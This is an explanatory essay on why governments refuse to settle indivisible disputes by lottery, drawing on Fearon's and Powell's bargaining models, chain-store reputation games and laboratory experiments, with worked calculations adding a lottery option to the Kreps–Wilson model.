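# Reputation for resolve as a reason to refuse to settle disputes by lottery

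## Why would anyone refuse a lottery that costs less than fighting?

An actor's reputation for resolve is what observers believe, based on its past conduct, about its willingness to suffer the losses of fighting rather than concede. Political scientists and economists use the idea to explain why governments fight over things that seem too small to be worth it. It may also explain why governments almost never draw lots for something that both sides want and cannot share, even though a lottery with odds that reflect each side's chances in a fight would spare them the fight.

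Suppose a region wants independence from its government. It either leaves or stays, and no halfway arrangement would satisfy both sides. The territory is an indivisible stake, something that must go whole to one side, or that the parties treat as if it must. The government, which holds the stake, is the defender, and the region is the challenger. If everyone expects the government to win a war six times in ten, the two sides could instead have someone blindfolded draw a ball from an urn with six white balls for the government and four black ones for the region. This is a matched lottery, a costless draw that gives each side the same chance of winning the stake as a war would, without anyone dying.

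### War as a costly gamble

The political scientist James Fearon put the underlying question in its modern form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Every side loses something by fighting, so both sides would have done better to agree at the start on whatever result the war produced. Fearon asked what stops rational leaders from reaching such an agreement, and he began by showing that under fairly mild conditions there is always one that both sides prefer to war.

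Fearon's model represents the disputed issue as a line from 0 to 1, on which state A wants an outcome near 1 and state B wants one near 0. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, measured relative to the value of the issue. War is a "costly lottery", worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B. If both sides are risk-neutral, they prefer any division between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> to fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a costlier war leaves more room for a deal.

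He illustrates it with two players who must divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each player, so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off. The view that war is a failure of bargaining is still the modern paradigm, according to IGCC (2025), a research institute of the University of California.

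Fearon's result requires an issue that the players can divide at any point. If the $100 in the example were a single banknote that nobody could break, one player would have to get nothing, which is less than the $30 that a fight is worth. Indivisibility alone therefore seems able to make war rational.

Fearon accepted the logic but doubted that it mattered much. He argued that most disputes between states have several dimensions, so a side that gives way on one can take money or something else in return. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. Even where an issue has only two possible outcomes, "some sort of random allocation or alternation" could create something in between. In the banknote example, a coin toss is worth $50 to each player, $20 more than the fight.

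People do use random devices to settle disputes. Fearon mentions mafia bosses who drew lots for construction contracts and so avoided wars between families. *Parity Promotes Peace*, a paper on settling conflicts this way, adds casting lots and reading cracks in fire-heated bones, which people once used to settle private disputes and make decisions about war. These cases differ from a government staking a province on a draw, since a mafia family that loses one construction contract, for example, can hope to win the next.

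To explain why states don't settle disputes this way, Fearon uses the example of the quarrel over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War. He supposes that nobody thought of letting the two candidates reign in alternate years, and that the idea would have violated too many conventions to work at home. He concluded that when an issue is indivisible in practice, the cause usually lies in domestic politics or some other mechanism rather than in the issue itself. That may well be right about kings, but it is an explanation by custom, and it doesn't explain why the custom survives when it does so much harm.

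### Powell's proof that both sides gain

Over the following decade, several scholars gave indivisibility a larger role than Fearon had. Ron Hassner studied sacred places, Monica Toft studied ethnic violence over territory, and Stacie Goddard argued that a territory comes to look indivisible because of how the parties justify their claims to it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replied that indivisibility does not explain war, however common it may be, and developed Fearon's passing remark about randomising into a proof.

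Let p be the government's chance of winning a war, and let d be the fraction of the territory's value that fighting destroys. The winner holds what is left, 1 − d, and the loser holds nothing. Fighting is therefore worth p(1 − d) to the government and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the region. Suppose that instead of fighting, they agree to a lottery that awards the territory to the government with probability p and to the region with probability 1 − p. The lottery is worth p to the government and 1 − p to the region, so the government gains pd and the region gains (1 − p)d compared with fighting. Both gains are positive whenever d is above zero and each side has some chance of winning.

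With p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, and the value of the undamaged territory set at 1, the figures are these:

| | Government | Region | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Matched lottery | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gain from the lottery | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The joint gain of 0.20 is the part of the territory's value that the war would have destroyed.

The proof applies to any procedure for settling the dispute, however many threats, offers and campaigns it involves. Any such procedure gives each side some probability of prevailing and involves some expected loss along the way. A lottery with the same probabilities and no losses is better for both sides. This holds even if leaders like to gamble. Fearon's bargaining range could vanish in that case, because a gambler may prefer a 60 per cent chance of everything to a guaranteed 60 per cent share. Powell's lottery gives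 the gambler that same chance without the losses from fighting.

The proof does need both sides to agree about the odds. Suppose the government puts its own chance of victory at 0.6 while the region puts its own at 0.7. Fighting then seems worth 0.48 to the government and 0.56 to the region. Those values add up to 1.04, but the two sides' chances in a lottery can't add up to more than 1. With d at 0.2, no lottery can satisfy both sides once their estimated chances of victory add up to more than 1.25. This disagreement is enough to explain some refusals, since each side thinks the proposed odds are unfair. Fearon traced such disagreements to military secrets that each side has good reason to keep. Powell instead assumed complete information, meaning that each side knows everything relevant about the other, and asked what could still go wrong.

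### Whether the loser will honour the draw

His answer is that the loser may not hand over the stake. This is a commitment problem: both sides prefer an agreement to fighting but cannot trust each other to keep it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which two firms prefer to an expensive lawsuit if their chances of winning are about the same in both. But they have no reason to choose arbitration if the loser can go to court anyway.

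In the table, a government that loses the draw gets nothing if it honours the result, but can expect 0.48 if it sends in the army. The region faces the same temptation if it loses, because a rebellion is worth 0.32 to it and compliance is worth zero. Whoever loses will therefore fight, as both sides know in advance, so the draw doesn't settle the dispute.

A lottery is more fragile in this respect than an ordinary compromise. If the territory were divisible and the two sides split it 60 to 40, each would hold more than it could expect from a war, and neither would have a reason to break the deal unless the balance of power changed. A lottery is attractive to both sides only until the draw, because the loser would then do better by fighting. To enforce the result, a court, an alliance or a great power would have to impose a penalty for defiance worth at least 0.48 of the territory's value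 for the government and at least 0.32 for the region.

A lottery can also be harder to accept if the stake would make the winner stronger. The territory might contain a mountain pass, or its population might supply soldiers for the next war. In Powell's model, patient states go to war rather than accept a shift in power that would raise the rival's chance of victory by more than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 here. A government with this worry expects the same opponent to return with a larger demand.

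Given his assumptions, Powell is right that indivisibility alone does not rule out a peaceful settlement, and that being unable to bind the loser is enough to prevent one. But his argument also implies that a government should accept the lottery once somebody can enforce the result.

### The others who are watching

That implication holds when there are only two parties and one stake. Many governments have several regions, and if one gets a lottery, the others will hear about it. The payoffs in Powell's model include only the territory in dispute, so nothing the government does there can affect what it keeps elsewhere.

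In the current dispute, the lottery leaves the government better off than fighting by 0.12 of the region's value. Suppose the government has other regions of equal value and would settle any later challenge with the same draw. Each later challenge would then turn a region it holds for certain into a 60 per cent chance of holding it, a loss of 0.4. If granting the first lottery leads to over 0.3 more challenges on average than fighting would, the later losses outweigh the initial gain. The government would then do better to fight, even if it completely trusted both the region and the enforcer.

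Whether onlookers would respond in that way depends on what they learn. Resolve is willingness to bear the costs of fighting rather than concede; in Fearon's notation, a resolute actor has a low c. Outsiders cannot observe resolve directly, and asking a government about it is useless, because an irresolute government gains as much as a resolute one from claiming to be resolute. Conduct is better evidence, because an actor with little resolve may be unwilling to bear the costs of fighting. A government can therefore build a reputation for resolve only if observers are uncertain about it. With the complete information that Powell assumed, everyone already knows the government's costs and can learn nothing more from its behaviour. He made this assumption to isolate causes of war that do not depend on uncertainty, and he acknowledged that most real cases involve both kinds of cause.

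Fearon describes the reputational motive some pages after his remark about lotteries, but he doesn't connect the two. A leader may choose a very damaging war over a deal if the deal would lead other states to conclude that the leader has much to lose from using force, because those states might then make demands of their own. He notes that people sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam in this way. Challengers can have the motive too. In Fearon's account, the Finns may have fought the Soviet Union, and the Chechens Russia, to become known as hard to subdue, even though they expected to lose.

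The idea is older than these models. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling argued that the United States had commitments in so many places because "our threats are interdependent". If it failed to react in one place, the Soviet Union would not believe that it would react in another. In his extreme example, a United States that let the Soviets have California and then attacked them when they reached for Texas would have misled them.

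Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast held by Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, is a more realistic example. Schelling thought that Washington might have been happier if the island had fallen to the Communists in 1949. By 1958 the official American view was that leaving it under duress would do the United States too much harm. Schelling argued that abandoning one commitment makes others less credible, but that the damage depends on what people had expected, which matters for lotteries. He thought the Berlin Wall would have embarrassed the United States less if nobody had expected it to try to stop such a thing.

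Applying Schelling's argument to a government and its regions takes an extra step. He cared most about American reputation with the Soviet and Chinese leaders, so the audience was largely the opponent itself, watching from one crisis to the next. A second region has its own grievances and strength, and it has to decide whether the government's treatment of the first region is a guide to its own prospects. Schelling also relied on examples and plausible reasoning, which is a reason to test the claim before relying on it. Economists later worked out the logic in a model of a chain store that faces one potential competitor after another. The main real cases are governments with several restless regions.

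A government deciding whether to accept a lottery has to consider both whether accepting would invite more demands and whether refusing would prevent them. A lottery for one region might well encourage its neighbours to make demands of their own. But the same neighbours might revolt even after a refusal, because their grievances are strong enough or because they conclude that the government responds only to force. The government would then have fought a war without getting the peace it hoped for.

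## How can fighting one challenger deter the next?

Fighting one challenger can deter the next only if the next one learns something from the fight. Economists found it surprisingly hard to build a model in which this happens. The difficulty first appeared in a story that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978, which Trockel (1986) retells in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*.

A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In each town, one local competitor can open a rival shop. The competitors decide one after another, each knowing what happened in the earlier towns. When a rival opens, the chain store can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. In Trockel's version, the store earns 5 in a town it has to itself, 2 in a town it shares and nothing in a price war. Sharing all 20 towns would bring in 40. If the store fought the first seven rivals and this scared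 off the next nine, those nine towns alone would bring in 45.

The chain store is in much the same position as a government with 20 restless regions. Selten showed that a fully rational store would never fight, even though fighting early seems profitable because it could deter later challengers.

### The chain-store paradox

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, reduced the story to a simple game. A defender faces several challengers in turn. Each challenger either stays quiet or makes a challenge, and the defender answers a challenge by conceding or fighting. Every encounter has these payoffs:

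| | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 0 | a |
| Challenge, and the defender concedes | b | 0 |
| Challenge, and the defender fights | b − 1 | −1 |

Fighting leaves the defender 1 worse off than conceding, but being left alone is worth a, which is greater than 1, so the defender gains more by deterring one challenger than it loses in one fight. A challenger gains b, which is between 0 and 1, from a concession and loses 1 − b in a fight. Its average gain from challenging is b minus the chance of a fight, so it challenges whenever that chance is below b.

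If there is only one challenger, the defender concedes, because its payoff is 0 if it concedes and −1 if it fights. The challenger foresees this, so it challenges. If the challenger believed a threat to fight, it would stay quiet and the defender wouldn't have to fight. But a rational challenger doesn't believe the threat, because the defender would have no reason to carry it out.

Selten's argument starts from the last of the 20 challengers. The defender has no later challenger to deter, so it concedes, and the last challenger, knowing this, makes its challenge. Since the twentieth will challenge whatever happens to the nineteenth, the defender would gain nothing by fighting the nineteenth and concedes again. The nineteenth can work this out, so it challenges too. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth, the seventeenth and so on back to the first, so every challenger makes a challenge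 and gets what it wants. Economists call this the chain-store paradox because the logic seems sound but few people expect a real chain store to behave like this.

The argument holds however often the store has already fought. Milgrom and Roberts (1981), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, note that even if the store had fought every earlier competitor, the next one would still expect a peaceful reception. It knows the store's payoffs, which fighting can't change. Trockel found this hard to accept, and thought an eighth competitor that had watched the store fight seven times could reasonably stay out. He showed that deterrence is a possible outcome, even with no doubt about payoffs, if one models the store as choosing its response before the competitor decides. The peaceful outcome also remains possible in his version.

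The argument also depends on there being a last challenger. Milgrom and Roberts point out that if challengers kept coming forever, the threat to fight could be credible even if they were certain what kind of defender they faced, though many other patterns of behaviour would be equally consistent with those assumptions. A government has a limited number of regions, so this result does not obviously apply to it.

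### A small chance that the defender is tough

Like Powell in his proof about lotteries, Selten assumed that everyone knows everyone's payoffs. Kreps and Wilson dropped that assumption. In their model, the defender is either weak or tough. A weak defender has the payoffs in the table. A tough defender gets 0 from fighting and −1 from conceding, so it fights every challenge. It may lose unusually little by fighting, or it may like being tough. A government could be tough because its leaders would rather lose soldiers than territory.

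The defender knows whether it is tough, but the challengers don't. They start with an estimate of the probability that it is, and they revise this estimate as they watch the defender. The current estimate, r, is the defender's reputation for resolve.

If nobody makes a challenge, the challengers learn nothing and r stays the same. After a fight, they apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let f be the probability that a weak defender would have fought. The new reputation is

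r′ = r / (r + (1 − r)f).

If a weak defender would never have fought, f is 0 and a single fight proves that the defender is tough. If a weak defender would certainly have fought, f is 1 and challengers learn nothing from the fight, because both types would have done so. The defender may still have to fight in that case to keep its reputation.

A concession is much more informative than a fight. A tough defender never concedes, so one concession proves that the defender is weak, and r drops to 0. The challengers are then back in Selten's game, where each of them makes a challenge and the defender always concedes. A weak defender therefore has to weigh the benefit of avoiding one fight against everything it could still gain from being left alone.

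Kreps and Wilson assume that a defender that concedes cannot win its reputation back by fighting the next challenger, because challengers, once convinced of its weakness, stay convinced. They admit that this assumption is partly arbitrary, since a defender known to be weak isn't expected to fight and probability theory has no rule for what challengers should believe if it does. Other assumptions would also work, as long as a concession damaged the defender's reputation enough. Kreps and Wilson also admit that they made reputation easy to destroy and that this strengthens their result: "The power of reputation seems to be positively related to its fragility." A government that could explain away a concession, for example by pointing out that the region was unusually well armed, would have less reason to fight.

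Working backwards from the end still shows when a weak defender fights, but the answer is now different.

The last challenger knows that only a tough defender will fight it. The chance of a fight is therefore r, and it makes a challenge if r is below b. With two challengers left, a weak defender would like to have a reputation of at least b after this encounter, so that the last challenger may stay quiet. If r is already above b, it fights for certain and keeps its reputation. If r is below b, there are two simple plans, and neither works:

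- If it always fought, a fight would tell the last challenger nothing. The reputation would stay below b and the last challenger would come anyway, so the fight would have been a waste.
- If it never fought, a fight would prove that the defender was tough. A weak defender would then want to fight in order to pass for a tough one.

The only consistent outcome is for the weak defender to fight some of the time, just often enough for a fight to raise its reputation to exactly b. The last challenger is then indifferent between staying quiet and challenging, and in equilibrium it stays quiet with probability 1/a. Fighting thus gives the weak defender a 1/a chance of gaining a, which is worth 1 on average and offsets the 1 it loses by fighting.

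When two challengers are left, the total chance of a fight is r/b, because all tough defenders and some weak ones fight. The next challenger therefore makes a challenge if r/b is below b, that is, if r is below b². By the same steps, when n challengers are left, the next one makes a challenge if r is below bⁿ and stays quiet if r is above it. Since b is less than 1, bⁿ shrinks quickly as n grows, so a smaller r is enough to deter the next challenger when more are left.

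### A worked example

Kreps and Wilson illustrate this with a starting reputation of 1/10 and b = 1/2, which means that a challenger challenges the defender whenever it thinks the chance of a fight is below 1/2. The following table applies their formulas to the end of the game. The last two rows show what happens if the defender has fought every challenge so far.

| Challengers left | Reputation above which the next stays quiet | Actual reputation | Chance that a weak defender would fight | Total chance of a fight | Challenge? |
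|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/10 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/10 | 7/9 | 0.8 | No |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/10 | 1/3 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 2, after one fight | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.5 | Indifferent |
| 1, after two fights | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | Indifferent |

As long as five or more challengers are left, even a weak defender would fight any of them, so they all stay quiet. When four are left, a weak defender might concede, but a fight is still likely enough to deter the next challenger. The first challenge comes when three are left. If the defender concedes, the other two also challenge and win concessions. If it fights, its reputation rises to 1/4, and the next challenger may or may not challenge. If that challenger stays quiet, the reputation remains at 1/4, which isn't enough to deter the last one.

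With 20 challengers, the first 17 would therefore stay quiet. The weak defender earns *a* from each of them and, on average, nothing from the last three, for a total of 17*a*. It gets 0 in Selten's version, which differs only in leaving out the one-in-ten chance that the defender is tough.

An even smaller doubt has the same effect if the game is longer. If the challengers think there is one chance in a thousand that the defender is tough, they do not challenge as long as more than ten stages are left, because ten halvings turn 1 into 1/1,024, just below one in a thousand.

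This result depends on b. Suppose challengers have much to gain from a concession and little to lose in a fight, so that b is 0.9. If the probability that the defender is tough is one in a thousand, it takes 66 remaining challengers to deter the next one. If it is one in ten, it takes 22. A government with five restless regions of this kind would get no deterrence at either probability. The first region would challenge it, because 0.9 to the fifth power is about 0.59, far above both probabilities.

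Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that deterrence can work even if every challenger knows for certain that the defender is weak, as long as none is sure that the others know. Each challenger then fears that the defender will fight it to impress the others. Selten's argument requires every challenger to know the payoffs, to know that the others know them, and so on without end. Kreps and Wilson call this a very strong assumption for real life, and they are surely right about governments and separatists.

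### Milgrom and Roberts's version

In Kreps and Wilson's example, the first 17 challengers never test the defender, so the defender never fights them. This makes the model hard to use as an explanation of war. It shows why regions might keep quiet, but the governments that interest Fearon and Walter do fight.

Milgrom and Roberts developed a parallel model that partly solves this problem. They assume that any defender who weighs its options loses something by fighting. But the challengers think there is a small chance that the defender follows a fixed rule of always fighting, and they may also allow for a defender that never fights. Reputation works in much the same way. Once the defender fails to fight, every later challenger knows that it doesn't always fight and can expect it to concede.

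The challengers in this model also differ. Some have such poor alternatives that they challenge even if they are certain the defender will fight, as the people of a desperate region might. Others have more to lose and watch what happens. The defender fights the desperate ones to deter the cautious ones. If the challengers think it possible that the defender never fights, one of them is also likely to test it early. A fight then rules out that possibility, and the defender's reputation jumps at once.

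Defenders also differ in how much a fight would harm them, so no one needs to act at random. At each stage, those who would be harmed least fight and the rest concede, and challengers don't know which kind they face. Milgrom and Roberts prove that any defender willing to fight when a given number of challengers are left would also fight if more were left. A government with many potential challengers should therefore fight more readily than an otherwise identical one with few, and this is the prediction researchers have tried hardest to test.

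Milgrom and Roberts offer some business cases that fit this explanation. Government inquiries in Britain and the United States in the early twentieth century found that some shipping companies used special "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers. Milgrom and Roberts concede that it is hard to know whether the companies did this to deter later entrants. The same difficulty arises with every real war that people explain by reputation, because a government may also fight simply to keep the disputed region.

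### What weakens the effect

A weak defender fights now to be left alone later, so fighting makes sense only if it cares enough about later encounters. Suppose it values each encounter at a fraction ρ of the one before, and an encounter without a challenge is worth a. At best, one fight deters all later challengers, which is worth ρa + ρ²a + ρ³a + …, or ρa/(1 − ρ). This exceeds the loss from the fight, set at 1, only if ρ is greater than 1/(a + 1). Kreps and Wilson show that below this level a weak defender concedes to the first challenge, and Milgrom and Roberts need a similar condition.

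With a = 2, the critical value of ρ is 1/3. This can be harder to satisfy than it sounds if challenges are far apart, because ρ measures the discount from one challenge to the next. If a government discounts the future by 10 per cent a year and expects a challenge every 11 years, its ρ is below 1/3. A president who expects to leave office before the next challenge may discount the future far more heavily.

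**Uncertainty about the challenger** makes a bigger difference. In the basic model, everyone knows that challengers would rather stay quiet than face a fight. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single challenger that can challenge repeatedly and may itself be tough, meaning that it gains from challenging even if the defender fights. Both sides then have a reputation to protect, because a challenger that backs off reveals that it is weak, just as a defender does by conceding.

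The result is a war of attrition, a contest in which each side keeps taking losses in the hope that the other will give up first. Two weak opponents may fight for some time, each pretending to be tough. In each round, a side that fights on accepts sure losses for a small chance that the other will give in. The longer both hold out, the more each suspects that the other really is tough. A weak side always gives up eventually. Fearon's suggestion that the Chechens fought Russia to become known as hard to subdue fits this version better than the basic one, in which challengers have no reputation to build.

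The value of the defender's reputation now depends on how it compares with the challenger's. Take a = 2 and b = 1/2, and suppose again that the defender is tough with probability 0.1. In Kreps and Wilson's continuous-time version of the game, the two sides are evenly matched if the challenger is tough with probability 0.32, the square root of 0.1. At or above that probability, a weak defender's expected gain is zero, however long the game lasts. If the challenger is tough with probability 0.2, a weak defender expects about 37 per cent of what it would get from a challenger known to be weak.

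A government facing many separate regions may be better off than one facing a single persistent rebel movement, because a challenger that gets only one chance has little reason to pretend to be tough. Kreps and Wilson found that when such challengers are either all weak or all tough, and the government doesn't know which, the first one nearly always stays quiet if it is weak. A weak government will often fight the first few challenges anyway to protect its reputation, because otherwise weak challengers would start to come forward too.

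The theory is also vague about where tough defenders come from. Milgrom and Roberts suggested that a firm might have committed itself in advance to fighting, for example by giving its managers contracts that reward it. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, examined whether a rational defender would make such a commitment. In their model, the tough defender is one that can bind itself at the start to a complete plan of when to fight and when to concede. Challengers observe this plan with a small chance of error. That chance of error is enough to restore Selten's result, in which every challenger challenges and nobody fights.

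If the defender plans any fights, there is a last challenger it plans to fight. The later ones will challenge anyway, so the only reason to fight this one is to deter it. A weak defender has every reason to copy the plan up to this point, since that protects its reputation. But if both types have behaved the same way so far, this challenger has learned nothing about which type it faces. It still thinks the defender is probably weak, and it knows that a weak defender will now concede. So it challenges, and the plan to fight it was a mistake. Publishing the plan doesn't help if challengers might misread it, because they have already worked out what plan the defender should have and will put any difference down to error.

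Adolph and Wolfstetter rule out plans that leave some responses to chance, and they acknowledge that allowing such plans might restore the value of commitment. Their result is still a problem for the idea that governments become tough on purpose. Reputation works in Kreps and Wilson's model because some defenders fight for reasons unrelated to reputation. A constitution that forbids secession may look like a visible commitment, but a region still has to guess whether the army would enforce it.

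In all these models, challengers learn about the defender only by watching it deal with other challengers. In practice, they can also read about military budgets, mutinies and opinion polls. Dilmé and Kolb (2025) added such information to the chain-store game in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*. After each encounter, everybody sees a signal that depends on the defender's type but not on what the defender has just done.

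Having more challengers to come therefore makes a reputation more valuable, but it also leaves more time for the signals to expose a weak defender. Dilmé and Kolb found that the outcome depends on how much is lost in a fight. If the loss is below a certain threshold, deterrence works as Kreps and Wilson described, and even a defender with a very poor initial reputation can deter early challengers if enough others are still to come. Above that threshold, a defender whose reputation is poor enough faces a challenge at the start, however many challengers are left.

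This limit applies even to a perfectly patient defender, because a weak defender can expect its reputation to last only a finite number of rounds before the signals reveal its weakness. The limit is higher when challengers lose more in a fight and lower when they gain more from a concession. Without signals, a defender that cared about the distant future almost as much as the present would accept almost any loss to keep its reputation. If the signals reveal almost everything, the advantage of a reputation nearly disappears. A secretive government should therefore find it easier to bluff than one whose army and finances are open to inspection.

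Small changes in what challengers know can thus turn complete deterrence into none at all. Kreps and Wilson thought that a theorist could probably get any result from a long game of this sort by choosing the right kind of uncertainty, and that game theory offers no help in choosing it. Their model shows that a weak defender can have good reason to fight, but experiments are needed to find out whether people in that position do.

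### Laboratory tests

In a laboratory version of the chain-store game, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994, *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*) had one subject play a monopolist who faced a series of different entrants over eight periods. Weak monopolists earned more in any single period by letting the entrant in, while strong ones earned more by fighting. Weak monopolists often fought all the entrants in the early periods, as Kreps and Wilson predicted and contrary to Selten's prediction.

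But they also did this in sessions where the experimenters had not put any strong monopolists into the game, and so had given the entrants no reason to think that a monopolist might gain from fighting. The entrants may still have doubted that every monopolist would give way, since some people enjoy a fight or make mistakes. It is also possible that few subjects worked backwards from the last period as Selten's argument requires. Jung and colleagues rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's more detailed predictions and also found important departures from broader versions of the theory.

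In *Reputation and Civil War*, Walter (2009) argues that governments refuse to negotiate with early separatist challengers in order to discourage later ones. Her evidence comes from experiments on undergraduates, statistics on self-determination movements, and case studies of Indonesia and the Philippines. An experiment can't show what a government would do, but it allows a researcher to change the number of challengers while keeping everything else the same.

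For *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) recruited subjects through a laboratory at Princeton University to play a game in which a defender faced a series of entrants. They paid subjects according to how they played. Each defender faced four entrants in some sessions and eight in others, and no subject took part in both kinds of session. Each defender had a one-in-three chance of being "committed", which made fighting its better option. An uncommitted defender earned 160 by backing down and 70 by fighting. Entrants knew the odds that a defender was committed and could see how it had answered every earlier challenge. The instructions called the players "first movers" and "second movers" and the two kinds of defender "type 1" and "type 2", to avoid suggesting how subjects ought to behave.

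Each defender had to state how it would respond to a challenge before learning whether the entrant had made one. Otherwise, a defender that deterred every challenge would never have revealed whether it was ready to fight.

The theory predicts that with eight entrants, uncommitted defenders will fight any early entrant who challenges them, and early entrants will stay out. With four, defenders have fewer later entrants to deter, so uncommitted defenders should back down much more often against the first three, and entrants should challenge sooner.

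Entrants who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge it than those who had never seen it do so. Most defenders also built reputations and benefited from doing so. This is good evidence for the theory's claim that observers treat past concessions as a guide to future ones, at least when they know that the defender's type is fixed and that every challenge is alike. Tingley and Walter note that real defenders may lose their resolve after repeated fights. They also say that a reputation for resolve carries over only to sufficiently similar situations, and two regions may not see their situations as similar.

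The prediction about the number of entrants was less successful. The theory predicted a large difference between defenders with four entrants and defenders with eight, but early in the game both were equally likely to fight. Four challengers may already seem like many to most people, in which case comparing one with four would have been more revealing. The result still matters for separatism, because Walter's explanation depends on governments responding to how many potential challengers they have.

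Defenders also fought less than the theory predicts against early entrants and more than it predicts against late ones, when they had few or no challengers left to deter. One would expect this from people who understand that fighting can deter but pay little attention to how many challengers remain, which would also help explain why the results for four and eight challengers looked alike. Tingley and Walter suggest that the timing could account for some of the disagreement among historical studies, because a researcher who looks only at early disputes would find weaker signs of reputation building than one who looks at later ones.

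Subjects fought more for reputation as they gained experience, though some continued to play badly. Tingley and Walter suggest that some of those who never built a reputation cared less about maximizing their earnings than the theory assumes, while others had trouble working out the best strategy. National leaders have advisers and much more at stake, so they may calculate better than the students did. But they may also care about things other than winning, as some students seem to have done.

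Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) make a more basic criticism of the chain-store experiments. They accept that weak incumbents fought early in Jung and colleagues' study, but they think the choices were far too simple to show much about real markets. They also discuss a classroom experiment with a richer market, in which the evidence on incumbents' strategies was mixed and incumbents only sometimes gained a monopoly. Their criticism is about price wars, but it also applies to governments. Subjects in Tingley and Walter's experiment could only fight or back down, but a government can also offer a region money, partial autonomy or a lottery. Its other regions would then have to decide what each offer reveals about its resolve.

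## Would agreeing to a lottery reveal weakness, or only make challenging cheaper?

When a government settles with one region by lottery, its other regions may conclude that it is afraid to fight, which damages its reputation for resolve. Or they may notice only that a challenge now leads to a lottery instead of a war. Challenging the government is then less dangerous even though its reputation is intact, and every region could ask for a lottery while still believing that the army was ready to fight.

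A brief search found no author who directly applies reputation for resolve to lotteries. Powell attributed the failure to use lotteries to the loser's inability to commit to the outcome. In Kreps and Wilson's model, the defender can only fight or concede. The calculations below, which appear in neither paper, add a lottery to that model.

### A lottery in the chain-store game

Suppose that a defender facing a challenge can also offer a draw, which the challenger wins with probability q. A challenger that wins gets what a concession would have given it. If it loses, the defender keeps the stake as though nobody had made a challenge. The draw costs nothing, and both sides honour the result. With a = 2, b = 1/2 and q = 0.3, the payoffs are these:

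| | Challenger | Weak defender | Tough defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Concession | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Fight | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Draw | 0.15 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The draw gives a weak defender a 70 per cent chance of 2, an average of 1.4. A tough defender has the same chance of 2 but also a 30 per cent chance of losing 1, so its average is 1.1. Both do better than they would by fighting. A tough defender would most like to be left alone, and the draw will probably give it the same result. In general, a tough defender's average payoff from the draw is (1 − q)a − q, which is above zero whenever q is below a/(1 + a), or 2/3 here.

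If both weak and resolute defenders would accept a single draw at these odds, onlookers learn nothing about a defender's resolve from seeing it accept. They would learn that it was weak if it conceded, because only a weak defender would do that.

The challenger must also agree to the draw, and it may prefer to hold out for a concession. If it thinks the chance of a fight is f, holding out is worth 0.5 − f to it and the draw is worth 0.15, so it accepts the draw only if f is above 0.35. If everyone knows that a government is weak, its regions will refuse a draw and demand everything. A government therefore needs some reputation for resolve before it can settle by lottery.

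### Odds that give weakness away

Accepting a lottery reveals weakness if the odds favour the challenger too much. At q = 0.7, the lottery is worth 0.6 to a weak defender, which is far better than a fight. To a tough defender it is worth −0.1, slightly worse than a fight, so only a weak defender would agree.

Kreps and Wilson gave fights fixed payoffs, but a real war is itself a gamble over the stake. Whether a lottery's odds are too generous therefore depends on each side's chance of winning the war. Suppose a region would win three times in ten. If keeping the region is worth 1 to the government, and the harm from war is 0.05 for a resolute government and 0.25 for an irresolute one, fighting is worth 0.65 to the resolute government and 0.45 to the irresolute one. A lottery that gives the region the same three-in-ten chance is worth 0.70 to either government, so both accept it. If the lottery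 gave the region a 45 per cent chance, it would be worth 0.55, and only the irresolute government would accept.

A government will accept a lottery as long as the region's chance of winning it exceeds the region's chance of winning a war by no more than the government would lose by fighting. The larger the gap, the more the government reveals about those losses by agreeing. Agreeing to a matched lottery, where the two chances are equal, reveals nothing in a single dispute, since every government that would lose anything by fighting should prefer it.

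Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, modelled a lottery whose odds did not match the players' strength. Two players compete for a prize worth 100 by spending money on a contest, and the stronger player gets a better chance of winning for the same spending. Before the contest, they can agree to a binding toss of a fair coin instead. A player four times as strong as its opponent wins the contest 80 per cent of the time and expects 64 after its spending, so it should refuse a coin toss worth 50. The weaker player expects only 4 from the contest and should accept. If one player is only one and a half times as strong as the other, the stronger player expects 36 from the contest, and both should choose the coin.

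In Kimbrough and colleagues' laboratory experiment, very unequal pairs entered the contest 63 per cent of the time, although the theory predicted they always would. Nearly equal pairs entered it 40 per cent of the time, although the theory predicted they never would. Many strong players therefore accepted a coin toss that gave their opponents far better odds than a contest would have. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that players made mistakes and had little reason to choose carefully, because the better choice was worth only 14 more to the stronger player in either case. An onlooker, however, might have taken the strong players' acceptance as a sign that they disliked fighting.

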